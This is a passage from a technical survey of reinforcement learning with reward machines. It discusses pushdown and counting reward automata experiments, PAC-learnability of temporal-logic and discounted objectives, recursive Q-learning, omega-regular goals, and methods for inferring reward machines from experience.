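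The paper presents the experiment as a case where pushdown reward machines are more sample efficient than counting automata. But an agent whose episodes end early also collects fewer samples, so the results mainly reflect computing time. Much of that time was avoidable, because the environment does not change during the additions and a training program could compute the final number directly with one multiplication and one addition.

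Even with this shortcut, the counter agent would probably have failed in the larger mazes, because it would have had to learn about as many situations as the full-stack agent. The full-stack agent also failed there, although its machine needs only one transition per move. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two Q-learning agents with a stack, which had the same machine and algorithm. This comparison supports the theoretical result that hiding most of the stack can make a policy much smaller without making it worse.

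CpRM was slow for a different reason. It stores every stack it has seen and goes through all of them after each step, so training slows down as the collection grows. With two working states, an agent that had seen all 51,492 stacks that ten moves can produce in the nine-cell grid would make more than 100,000 updates per step.

Most of this work is unnecessary for the agent that sees only the top symbol. An event removes at most one symbol, so the top two symbols determine what the agent can see before and after the event. Four directions give only 21 strings of up to two symbols, so 42 updates per step would cover every case. With this method, the agent might also have solved the larger mazes, but nobody has tested this.

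In a harder version, the agent first finds a safe place, then collects several treasures, retracing its steps to the safe place after each one. At the end it retraces its original path to the exit. This makes fuller use of the stack, because the path to the safe place has to stay at the bottom while the agent adds and removes the path to each treasure on top of it.

For this version, Varricchione and colleagues used longer episodes than before and trained only the two Q-learning agents that have a stack, because they expected the others to run out of time. The top-symbol agent learned to complete the task in both a 10 × 10 and a 20 × 20 maze, but the full-stack agent did not learn to complete it in either. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a task with nested paths, but it does not compare the stack with any other kind of memory.

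### Deliveries

In the delivery task, the agent moves on a 20 × 20 grid with several locations of each type, such as shopping malls and clothing stores. At the start of an episode, it receives a sequence of types to visit, drawn from a fixed set of sequences. The machine keeps the remaining types on its stack. Since the set is finite, the task is regular, so the stack is convenient but not necessary.

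With eight deliveries in both training and testing, the results depended on the algorithm as well as on what the agent could see:

| Algorithm | Top symbol | Top two symbols | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Solved | Not solved | Not solved; stayed at −1 |
| Hierarchical | Solved | Solved | Solved, but less consistently |
| CpRM | Solved | Solved | Solved |

The CpRM agents learned fastest. The method works better here than in the mazes because there are few stacks to go through. An agent working through a sequence of eight types encounters at most nine different stacks, including the empty one.

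Varricchione and colleagues designed the task to show that an agent can benefit from seeing more than the top symbol. For instance, an agent that has to visit a mall and then a clothing store should choose a mall close to a clothing store. The evidence for this benefit is modest. The hierarchical agent that saw two symbols learned faster than the one that saw only one, but both eventually completed the task, and with Q-learning, seeing the second symbol made performance worse. PaintWorld shows the benefit more clearly.

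In a second version, the agents trained with four deliveries per episode but had to make eight in the tests. Varricchione and colleagues trained only agents that see one or two symbols. The CpRM agents learned to complete the longer sequences fairly quickly, and the agents using the hierarchical method did so by the end of training. The Q-learning agents kept improving but did not learn to complete them.

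Longer sequences look much the same to these agents as shorter ones, which helps them generalize. An agent that sees only that the next stop is a mall gets the same input whether three or seven more stops follow. An agent that sees the full stack would have to handle eight-symbol stacks, which never occurred in training. The result is therefore evidence that a policy with a limited view of the stack can carry over to longer tasks, but not that a policy with a full view can.

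### Touching balls in the right order

The last experiment has continuous movement. Eight balls carry the numbers 2 to 9. The agent touches each once, in any order, and the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto the stack each time. Two more balls, 0 and 1, stand for even and odd. The agent then has to empty the stack by repeatedly touching the ball that matches the top symbol, which removes that symbol.

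Varricchione and colleagues trained three agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for neural networks. The first had the pushdown reward machine and saw the top stack symbol. The other two had no machine, but one of them had a recurrent network, which could carry information from one step to the next.

On a 17 × 17 map, the agent with the machine learned the task very quickly. Its performance dipped slightly between the 5th and 20th training episodes and then recovered. The recurrent agent improved considerably, but its results still varied widely at the end of training. The plain PPO agent improved only near the end. On a 20 × 20 map, the agent with the machine completed the task consistently from the 20th episode on, while the other two never learned it.

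Varricchione and colleagues conclude that the machine is crucial for this task and outperforms recurrent networks. But the agents differ in the information they receive as well as in their memory. At every step of the second phase, the machine indicates which ball its agent should touch next. The recurrent agent has to learn from rewards alone that the order matters, that only even and odd count, and that it must reverse the sequence. The experiment shows that this information is very valuable, but it does not test whether a recurrent network could store the sequence if the agent were given the rule.

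The comparison also does not show that the agent needs a stack. With four even and four odd balls, only 70 orders of "even" and "odd" are possible. A finite reward machine could keep track of them all with 431 working states, 181 for the incomplete sequences of the first phase and 250 for the non-empty stacks of the second. If this machine showed the agent only which ball must come next, the agent would have the same information as with the stack. The comparison included neither such a machine nor a recurrent agent that also sees the top symbol.

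PPO learns only from steps the current policy has chosen, so it cannot use CpRM's invented experiences. Varricchione and colleagues also tried CpRM with soft actor-critic, a neural-network algorithm that can use these experiences, but training did not finish within their server's time limit.

### Replications and related tests

No independent replication or larger test of these experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest is the letter-grid experiment of Varricchione and colleagues, in which CQL again learned much faster than Q-learning with the same counting automaton. However, they ran the original code, so an error in it would have affected both sets of results. The results of Donnelly and colleagues are also consistent with this finding.

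*About Time* (2025) tests counterfactual updates with another kind of memory. Its timed reward machines have clocks, so a reward can depend on how long the agent takes. In one task, a taxi must pick up a passenger, visit a green location and drop the passenger off, all within time limits. In another, an agent on a frozen lake must reach three goals in order, avoid the holes and move slowly.

The counterfactual experiences in this test vary only the clock values and the delays, and keep the machine state fixed. They still led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in both tasks. This suggests that counterfactual updates can help even if they change only the numbers that a machine stores. CQL also changes stored numbers to carry experience from one count to another.

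## Which tasks can be learned from a finite number of samples

Nobody could predict how many steps the agents in the training experiments would need to learn by trial and error. For some tasks, one can calculate the number of steps needed without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how much late rewards count, and much less on the task's class.

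### PAC-learnable objectives

An objective $\kappa$ gives every infinite run of an environment a score. The score can be, for example, the discounted sum of rewards, or 1 if the run completes a task and 0 otherwise. The value $V^\pi$ of a policy is its expected score, and $V^*$ is the supremum over all policies. A learning algorithm samples $N$ steps, during which it may return to the starting state at any point, and then outputs a policy $\hat\pi$.

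The objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if there are an algorithm and a function $C$ such that, in every environment with states $S$ and actions $Act$ and for all $\varepsilon > 0$ and $0 < \delta < 1$, at most $C(1/\varepsilon, 1/\delta, |S|, |Act|)$ samples are enough to ensure

$$\Pr\big(V^{\hat\pi} \geq V^* - \varepsilon\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

$C$ does not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses two versions of this definition. In one, $C$ limits only the number of samples, and the algorithm can freely look up the exact score of any infinite run. In the other, $C$ limits the number of computation steps, so the algorithm has to compute the scores itself. Many definitions also require $C$ to be a polynomial, but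 this one allows any finite bound.

### Why "eventually reach A" is not learnable

Suppose an agent is in a room with a red lever and a blue lever. One lever opens a door to A with probability $p$ each time the agent pulls it. The other drops the agent into a pit it cannot escape, also with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. In the environment $E_{\text{red}}$ the red lever opens the door, and in $E_{\text{blue}}$ the blue one does. An agent that always pulls the correct lever reaches A with probability one for any $p > 0$.

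If the agent pulls levers $N$ times during sampling, nothing happens on any of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. The samples then look the same in both environments, so they cannot help the algorithm to choose. If its policy reaches A with probability $x$ in $E_{\text{red}}$, it does so with probability $1-x$ in $E_{\text{blue}}$, because the door and the pit have changed places. For $\varepsilon < \tfrac12$, the policy can be near-optimal in only one of them. In at least one environment, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs

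$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 161 samples if $p = 0.01$, 16,094 if $p = 0.0001$ and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. All these environments have three states and two actions, so $C$ would have to give the same number for all of them. No finite number is large enough.

The example and the bound come from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), which studies linear temporal logic (LTL) on infinite runs. The paper proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run settle whether the formula holds. "Reach A within five steps" is therefore learnable, but "eventually A" (A happens at some point) and "always not B" (B never happens) are not.

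The general proof shows that every other formula has a run that ends in a loop and remains undecided forever. The run satisfies the formula if it stays in the loop, but after any number of rounds a certain continuation would violate it, or the other way round. For "never enter B", the loop can be waiting, and the continuation enters B. Such a run can be used to build two environments like the rooms with the levers. The agent goes around the loop until it leaves with a small probability $p$, and its choice of action determines whether it enters a part where the formula holds or one where it fails.

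Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for LTL objectives in the lever environments, with five values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They measured how often each algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. The number of samples needed to learn such a policy nine times out of ten rose steeply as $p$ fell.

Without a discount or a time limit, the argument applies to tasks in every class. If a task language contains some trace $w$ but not the empty trace, we can build an environment where the events in one part spell out $w$ and nothing happens in the other. The agent succeeds only if it leaves the room through the correct door, so the task is not PAC-learnable. This is true of all five grid tasks, including the regular task "A then B".

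### Discounting and computable rewards

Discounting makes the lever problem learnable, but it does not make the correct lever any easier to find. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for reaching A, always pulling the correct lever is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-p)^t p = \frac{p}{0.01 + 0.99p}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, this is about 0.0001, so for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ every policy is near-optimal. The choice of lever matters only if $p$ is above roughly 0.0001, and then about 23,000 pulls are enough to see the door open or the pit appear with probability 0.9. The agent can infer the correct lever from either event. Discounting therefore provides a guarantee by giving very late successes almost no value, which changes the objective if the designer cares about them.

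Yang and colleagues (2023) generalise this idea. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Yang and colleagues prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable in samples by ignoring everything after step $H$ and treating each possible history up to that point as a separate state. This gives an ordinary decision problem with finitely many states and steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist. The number of histories is enormous, but finite and independent of the transition probabilities.

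"Eventually reach A" is not uniformly continuous. Two runs can share any finite number of initial steps and still score differently, because one later reaches A and scores 1 while the other never reaches it and scores 0.

An objective is learnable in computation if it is computable, meaning that a program can read a run step by step and output its score to any desired accuracy. Such a program can be used to compute a horizon $H$ that works for all runs. On any run, it reads only finitely many steps before it gives an answer accurate to within $\varepsilon$. The histories on which it has not yet answered form a tree, and each history has finitely many possible next steps. If the tree were infinite, it would therefore contain an infinite branch, which is a run on which the program never answers. Since the program answers on every run, the tree is finite, and another program can explore it completely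 to find $H$.

Yang and colleagues prove that both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, although they know of no objective in the literature that is learnable without meeting them.

They apply the result to discounted reward machines. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, everything after the first $H$ steps contributes at most

$$\sum_{t=H}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{\max} = \frac{\gamma^H r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

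For a task with a single final reward of 1, the bound is $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this falls below 0.01 at $H = 459$, so anything that happens after 459 steps changes the return by less than 0.01. If the machine can give a reward of up to 1 on every step, the horizon is 917 steps. The published formula for $H$ divides by $\log_2\gamma$ rounded up to a whole number, which is zero for every $\gamma$ between ½ and 1. Removing the rounding corrects the formula.

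The proof requires only that the reward machine's rewards are bounded and that a program can compute each one. It therefore also covers pushdown reward machines and counting reward automata whose silent transitions always end, and hence every decidable task. The agent can learn the discounted version of "three equal counts" with a guarantee, but not the undiscounted version of "visit A", so a task's class does not determine whether it can be learned.

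Suppose the agent in the halting-program task receives its discounted reward as soon as it steps onto C, if the program it has spelled out eventually halts. This objective is uniformly continuous, so it is PAC-learnable in samples if the algorithm can look up the scores, but it is not PAC-learnable in computation. For any program $M$, one could build an environment with two routes. One spells out $M$, and the other takes a little longer and spells out a program that certainly halts. The shorter route is better exactly if $M$ halts. A learning algorithm with bounded computation would find the better route with high probability, so running it enough times would solve the halting problem.

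If the automaton instead pays only when its step-by-step simulation of the program halts, the discounted task becomes learnable in computation too.

### Samples for the environment, computation for the machine

Treating every history as a separate state gives a finite but very poor bound on the number of samples. A much better bound is possible if the agent has the machine, because then only the environment is unknown. The agent can estimate the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ from samples and use the machine to calculate the best policy under these estimates.

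Suppose the estimates $\hat p$ are accurate enough that

$$\sum_{s'} \big|\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big| \leq \eta \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Fix any policy, including one that depends on the entire history. The probability of a run of $H$ steps is a product of the policy's action probabilities, which are the same in both environments, and $H$ transition probabilities. Now replace $p$ with $\hat p$ in one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probabilities of all runs by at most $\eta$ in total, because the probabilities for the earlier and later steps still add up to 1. After $H$ replacements,

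$$\sum_{\text{runs}} \big|\hat P^\pi(\text{run}) - P^\pi(\text{run})\big| \leq H\eta.$$

The machine assigns the same return to a run in both environments, so if all returns are between 0 and $G$, the policy's expected return changes by at most $\tfrac12 H\eta G$. The policy that is best under the estimates may look better than it is by up to this amount, and the truly best policy may look worse by as much. Choosing the first policy instead of the second therefore loses at most $H\eta G$, and setting $\eta = \varepsilon/(HG)$ keeps this loss to at most $\varepsilon$.

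By a standard inequality for estimated distributions, this accuracy holds for all pairs with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the agent samples every pair of state and action

$$n = \frac{2H^2G^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(|S|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{|S||Act|}{\delta}\right)$$

times. The total is $n\,|S|\,|Act|$. It depends on the environment, the horizon and the size of the rewards, but not on the number of states, stacks or counter values of the machine.

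The treasure task has ten environment states, counting the outside of the grid, and six actions. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $H = 10$, the bound is about 17 million samples, far more than such a small grid should need in practice. But raising $H$ to 20 multiplies the bound by only four, while the number of stacks that can occur grows more than 30,000-fold.

This calculation assumes that the agent can sample any pair it likes. A real agent has to get there first, and some states may be almost out of reach. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, solve this with a sharper version of the argument, in which an error counts only as much as the policy visits the pair in question. Hard-to-reach states then matter little. Their agent first learns, for each state, how to get there, and then collects runs with a random mixture of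 these policies. The number of exploration episodes is of the order of

$$\frac{|S|^5|Act|^3H^2G^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

plus a term that matters less for small $\varepsilon$ and up to logarithmic factors. The agent needs no reward during this phase. One set of samples therefore serves for any non-Markovian reward with returns up to $G$, so the agent could use it for all the grid tasks with decidable languages.

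Lin and Zhang assume that a planner can then find a policy within $\alpha$ of the best one under the estimates, so the final policy is within $\varepsilon + \alpha$ of the optimum. A richer class of tasks makes this planning harder. For a reward machine, the planner can work backwards from step $H$ and compute one value per step for each of the $|S| \times |U|$ pairs. For the treasure task, the same method must cover every stack that can occur, unless the planner can determine that the top symbol is enough. In the word-repeating task that made thresholds undecidable, a planner that tries every word of length $n$ over two letters must evaluate $2^n$ words. For decidable tasks in general, no single formula limits how long a program may take to evaluate one trace.

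### Why Q-learning on the product process needs more samples

Tabular Q-learning never estimates $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Each step updates only the current configuration's table entry, so an agent in the treasure maze that learns where moving left leads with one set of stack contents has to learn it again when the contents change.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the best possible rate for a table of states and actions as order $|S||Act|H^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For an algorithm that treats the product as an arbitrary decision process, $|S|$ becomes the number of product states, which multiplies this rate by the number of configurations. For the office errand with up to 100 items of mail, even the smallest finite automaton has 5,153 states, so the guarantee would require about 5,000 times as many samples as for the environment alone. If the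 number of states has no useful limit, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a worst-case lower bound proportional to the smallest of $|Act|^H$, the number of candidate policies and the number of state-action pairs.

Lin and Zhang make a similar comparison for regret, the total reward an agent loses during training because it does not yet follow the best policy. For a machine with $|U|$ states and training over $T$ steps, the best guarantee for a standard algorithm on the product grows like $\sqrt{H|U||S||Act|T}$. Their algorithm pools its observations of each cell across all machine states, which removes the factor $|U|$. For the 5,153-state machine, this lowers the leading term by a factor of about 72. The simple form of the guarantee requires $T \geq H^3|S|^3|Act|^2$, which is about 93 million steps for nine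 cells, four actions and episodes of 20 steps. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) also uses the machine's structure to lower regret, for tasks where the agent maximises its average reward per step.

The counterfactual updates of CRM, CQL and CpRM give Q-learning some of this advantage, because each step also updates the entries for other configurations. As with an explicit model of the environment, this reduces the number of samples needed but requires more computation, which slowed CpRM down in the mazes. The convergence proof for CRM does not establish how many samples are enough.

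### Recursive Q-learning

With discounting, a program can approximate the value of the best policy. Even then, Hahn and colleagues prove that no program can decide in general whether some policy in a recursive decision process has a value above a given number. Their proof uses probabilistic automata that break down with a fixed probability after each letter, which has the same effect as a discount.

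A program can still calculate the best value to within any $\varepsilon$ by looking far enough ahead. This settles the comparison unless the value is too close to the threshold, in which case the program can try a smaller $\varepsilon$. If the value exactly equals the threshold, the program may never stop. PAC learning avoids this problem because it requires only a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one.

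Hahn and colleagues prove that the best value in a recursive process is PAC-learnable without discounting under three assumptions:

- Every policy ends the run in finite expected time, with a common limit, and this remains true if the transition probabilities change slightly.
- The expected height of the stack falls over time. After $k$ steps it is at most $c_0 - \mu\sum_{i=1}^k p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the run is still going after $i$ steps.
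- The expected total reward of every policy lies between $-b$ and $b$.

The algorithm requires $c_0$, $\mu$ and $b$ as inputs. It estimates the transition probabilities and stops looking ahead after $k = \lceil c_0 b/(\mu\varepsilon)\rceil$ steps, which leaves a finite decision process.

The constants serve the same purpose as the discount factor and can be calculated from it. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, they are $b = 100$, $c_0 = 101$ and $\mu = 0.01$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives a cutoff of 101 million steps, whereas the direct calculation for discounted rewards gave 917. The theorem shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but the cutoffs it gives are far too large to guide training, and it does not guarantee fast planning.

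Hahn and colleagues also propose Recursive Q-learning, an algorithm that learns without estimating the transition probabilities. It replaces the stack with a short list of numbers, one for each exit of the current component. Each number is the reward the agent can expect after leaving through that exit. If two stacks have the same list, the agent should behave the same way with either, even if their contents differ.

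The algorithm learns a value $q(s,v,a)$ for each position $s$, list $v$ and action $a$:

1. When the agent makes a call, the algorithm looks up the current estimates for the positions after each possible return. These form the new list, and it puts the old list on a stack.
2. It subtracts the smallest number from the whole list, because only the differences between exits affect the best choice. If the exits are worth 3 and 5, the list becomes $(0,2)$, the same as for exits worth 10 and 12. It adds the 3 or 10 back when it updates the value of the call.
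3. When the agent leaves through an exit, the algorithm uses that exit's number as the estimate of all future reward, and takes the old list from the stack.

If each component has only one exit, subtracting the smallest number always leaves 0, so the list carries no information and the table needs only one entry per position and action. The value of a call is the best value inside the component plus the best value after the return. Hahn and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal values in this case if every policy ends the run in finite expected time, the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent tries every action in every position infinitely often. They also show that these processes are efficiently PAC-learnable if one knows an upper limit on the expected length of a run.

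With several exits, they prove convergence only if the environment is deterministic. The lists can then contain any real numbers, so a table has to round them. The treasure and battery tasks need several exits, so the guarantee does not cover them if moves can fail at random.

The recursive method found the best policy in three experiments with ten runs each. The tasks were choosing servers for a computing job that can split into smaller jobs, climbing out of an endlessly deep cave, and the palindrome task with an announced midpoint. Ordinary Q-learning and its neural-network version did not find a good policy in the same time, but these agents could not see the stack and treated calls and returns like any other move. Comparing the recursive method with an agent that sees the top of the stack would be a harder test of the lists.

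### Objectives for runs that never end

A patrol robot should keep visiting A and B forever, so no finite trace completes its task. The $\omega$-regular languages extend regular languages to such objectives. In the most common definition, a finite automaton reads an infinite sequence of events and accepts it if the automaton passes through marked states infinitely often. The $\omega$-regular languages include everything LTL can express on infinite runs, so some $\omega$-regular objectives are not PAC-learnable.

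Learning becomes possible if the agent knows something about how long it takes to observe the environment's long-run behaviour. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure this with the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. Within $T$ steps, the agent has visited every state of such a set twice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whichever action it assigns to each state. In the two-lever example, $T$ is about 3,000 if $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

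The algorithm treats every action it has not yet tried often enough as if it were certain to succeed. The policy that looks best is therefore either near-optimal or leads the agent to try one of these actions. If the algorithm is also given $T$, a polynomial number of samples is enough, on the order of $|S|^3|Act|T^3/\varepsilon^4$ up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the set of product states.

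In one test, the agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair and guarantees only a success probability within $6\varepsilon = 0.3$ of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it produced was optimal. A second test suggested that far fewer samples would usually be enough.

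*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) uses a lower limit on the smallest positive transition probability instead of $T$. Perez and colleagues show how to convert such a limit into a bound on $T$, but the bound can be extremely loose. In their grid, the smallest probability is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

Some designers want to combine a long-run requirement with ordinary rewards. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a robot that patrols four rooms and can save time by repairing a dangling wire, at a 20 per cent risk of being disabled. With discounted rewards alone, the risky repair is optimal. With an omega-regular reward machine, the robot first maximises the probability that the patrol continues for ever and only then the discounted reward, so it takes the longer route.

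An optimal policy may not exist for such a pair of goals. If action $a$ gives a reward of 1, action $b$ gives none and the agent must use $b$ infinitely often, the agent can always do better by delaying the first $b$ a little longer. The paper shows how Q-learning can find near-optimal policies if the long-run goal is given a large enough weight, but how large depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know.

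*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) trains agents in one unending run, without returning them to the start. Its method maximises the average reward per step and covers objectives that no finite beginning can violate, such as the patrol. The method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out pits and traps, but the proof gives no bound on the number of samples. In the paper's tests, it was more effective than methods based on discounting.

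*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives a bound on the number of samples needed by agents that can sample any state and action at will and must keep returning to certain states under a constraint. The bound is close to the best possible, but extending it to all $\omega$-regular objectives remains an open problem. In the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) criticises existing provably optimal methods for LTL as very sample-inefficient and hard to tune. Shao's method adds counterfactual updates to Q-learning and needs fewer samples.

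An agent that has learned from finitely many samples knows the transition probabilities only to within some margin, so a cautious planner has to allow for every value in that margin. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that, if the agent sees the full state, this planning problem for $\omega$-regular objectives is in both NP and coNP, so it is probably not among the hardest problems in NP. If the agent sees only part of the state, several versions of the problem are undecidable, even though the objectives need only a finite automaton.

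## When the agent is not given the machine

Most of the methods so far need a designer to supply the machine. Without a machine, the agent sees only events and rewards, and has to find out which parts of the history matter. Its main clue is that the same step sometimes earns a reward and sometimes does not.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns a finite automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. For reward machines, the learner uses a membership query to find out what rewards a trace earns. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete machine and the teacher returns a trace on which its rewards are wrong, if there is one.

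The algorithm searches for the classes of equivalent histories. It keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the last reward that the continuation earns after that history. Histories with different rows cannot be equivalent, so they need different states.

Take "A then B", in a version where the episode goes on after the reward but pays nothing more. The correct machine has three states. With single events as continuations, the table contains these rows:

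| History | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rows match, so the first hypothesis has two states and rewards the agent every time it visits A and then B. The teacher returns the counterexample ABAB, because its second B earns no reward. The learner adds the continuation AB as a fourth column. The final reward of this continuation is 1 after the empty history and after A, but 0 after AB. AB therefore gets its own state, and the second hypothesis is correct. The learner needs ten rows in total to fill in all the transitions, which takes at most 40 membership queries.

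Every counterexample reveals at least one new class, so the learner makes at most $n-1$ wrong hypotheses for a machine with $n$ states. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of events, the length of the longest counterexample and $n$.

A reinforcement-learning agent has no such teacher. To answer a membership query, it must steer the environment through the trace, which walls or chance may prevent. It also cannot request a counterexample, so it must keep acting until a reward contradicts its machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) cites work that adapts the approach to reward automata despite these difficulties.

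### Inferring the machine and the policy together

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, do without queries. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary machine and repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays an episode and runs Q-learning as if the current machine were correct, updating the estimates for every machine state.
2. It compares the rewards it received with those the machine predicts. If they differ, it stores the trace as a counterexample.
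3. After a counterexample, it finds a smallest machine that reproduces all stored traces, and starts Q-learning again with that machine.

For the same three-state task, learning could go like this:

| New counterexample | Rewards | States | Prediction of the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | Nothing pays |
| AB | 0, 1 | 1 | Every visit to B pays |
| B | 0 | 2 | Every visit to B pays once the agent has visited A |
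| ABB | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | B pays if the agent has visited A since the last B |
| ABAB | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | Only the first B after an A pays |

Wrong machines are useful here because each one leads the agent to pursue a reward that does not exist, and the agent's failure to receive that reward provides the next counterexample.

The third step takes the most computation. Deciding whether a machine with at most $k$ states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, which follows from a 1978 result by E. Mark Gold. Xu and colleagues suggest writing the question as a logical formula for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and giving each formula to a solver until one has a solution. A faster method starts with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of a stored trace, then merges states as long as the machine still fits the data. This method runs in polynomial time but may miss the smallest machine.

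If the algorithm always finds a smallest machine, it converges to an optimal policy with probability one, provided that episodes last at least $2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1) - 1$ steps, where $|U|$ here includes final states. This length ensures that any relevant error in a hypothesis can show up within one episode. For "A then B" on the nine-cell grid, the minimum is 4,095 steps, although the task takes only three. The theorem doesn't bound the number of episodes the agent needs. The machine the algorithm finds may also differ from the designer's on traces that the environment never produces.

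Xu and colleagues' experiments used the faster method, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, a simulated car had to stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads, and not at all on priority roads. Their agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two baselines still received almost no reward after up to two million steps. One baseline was a Q-learning agent that saw only which events had occurred at least once. It could not tell whether the car had already stopped at the current intersection, so it was bound to do poorly.

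The agent still needs a labelling function, but it does not always need rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine from observations of an optimal policy instead.

### When the environment also depends on the history

In a regular decision process, a finite automaton reads the history and determines the probabilities of the next observation and the reward. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid with two rows and an enemy in every column. Each enemy has two possible probabilities of standing in the first row, and every collision switches all enemies from one to the other. To predict them, the agent has to know whether it has had an even or odd number of collisions.

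History equivalence now becomes statistical. Two histories are equivalent if every possible future is equally likely after both. Ronca and De Giacomo's agent acts at random, merges histories whose recorded futures look alike, and plans as if the merged histories were the states of an MDP. How long this takes depends on four properties of the process:

- the number of states $n$ of the smallest automaton;
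- the reachability $\rho$, the smallest probability of reaching a given automaton state within $n$ random actions;
- the distinguishability $\mu$, such that any two inequivalent histories give some future probabilities that differ by more than $\mu$;
- the smallest positive probability $\eta$ of any observation.

If the agent knows an upper limit $\hat n$ on the number of states, the expected number of actions is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

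$$\frac{|Act|\,\hat n\,|\Sigma|}{\rho\,\eta}\left(\frac{1}{\mu^2} + \frac{\hat n^2\,|\Sigma|^2\,|Act|^2 R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of possible combinations of action, observation and reward, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. This is polynomial, but for $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount alone contributes a factor of $10^{12}$. Without the limit $\hat n$, it contributes $10^{60}$. An agent that has the machine can manage with a number of samples that does not depend on the machine's size at all.

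Ronca and De Giacomo also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can be polynomial if any of these parameters is left out. The parameter $\mu$ is needed because an automaton can encode a parity function, which indicates whether an even number of certain bits are 1. Identifying those bits is thought to be hard when some of the function's outputs are wrong.

A small $\mu$ can be an artefact of how one compares futures. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from recorded episodes. In its example, a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, and the cells in between look the same. Halfway along, the two possible histories differ only in futures where the agent walks back to the sign or reaches the goal. Any single such future is unlikely. Deb and colleagues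 give a path of six random moves a probability of $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 per cent, and this probability shrinks exponentially as the corridor gets longer.

They therefore compare sets of futures, such as those in which the agent sees a particular sign at some point. In long episodes, this set has probability near 1 after one history and 0 after the other. The stated bound on the amount of data grows like $1/\mu$, but the statistical test it relies on needs on the order of $1/\mu^2$ episodes to detect a difference of $\mu$.

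In the corridor, the new method found an automaton with 18 states and a policy with an average reward of 4. FlexFringe, an established program for learning automata, found one with 29 states and a policy that received no reward. The new method also did better in the largest of the five test environments (0.91 against 0.33), although its automaton there had 5,134 states. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) infers a separate machine for each of the two kinds of memory, one for the rewards and one for the dynamics.

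### Why stacks and counters are harder to infer

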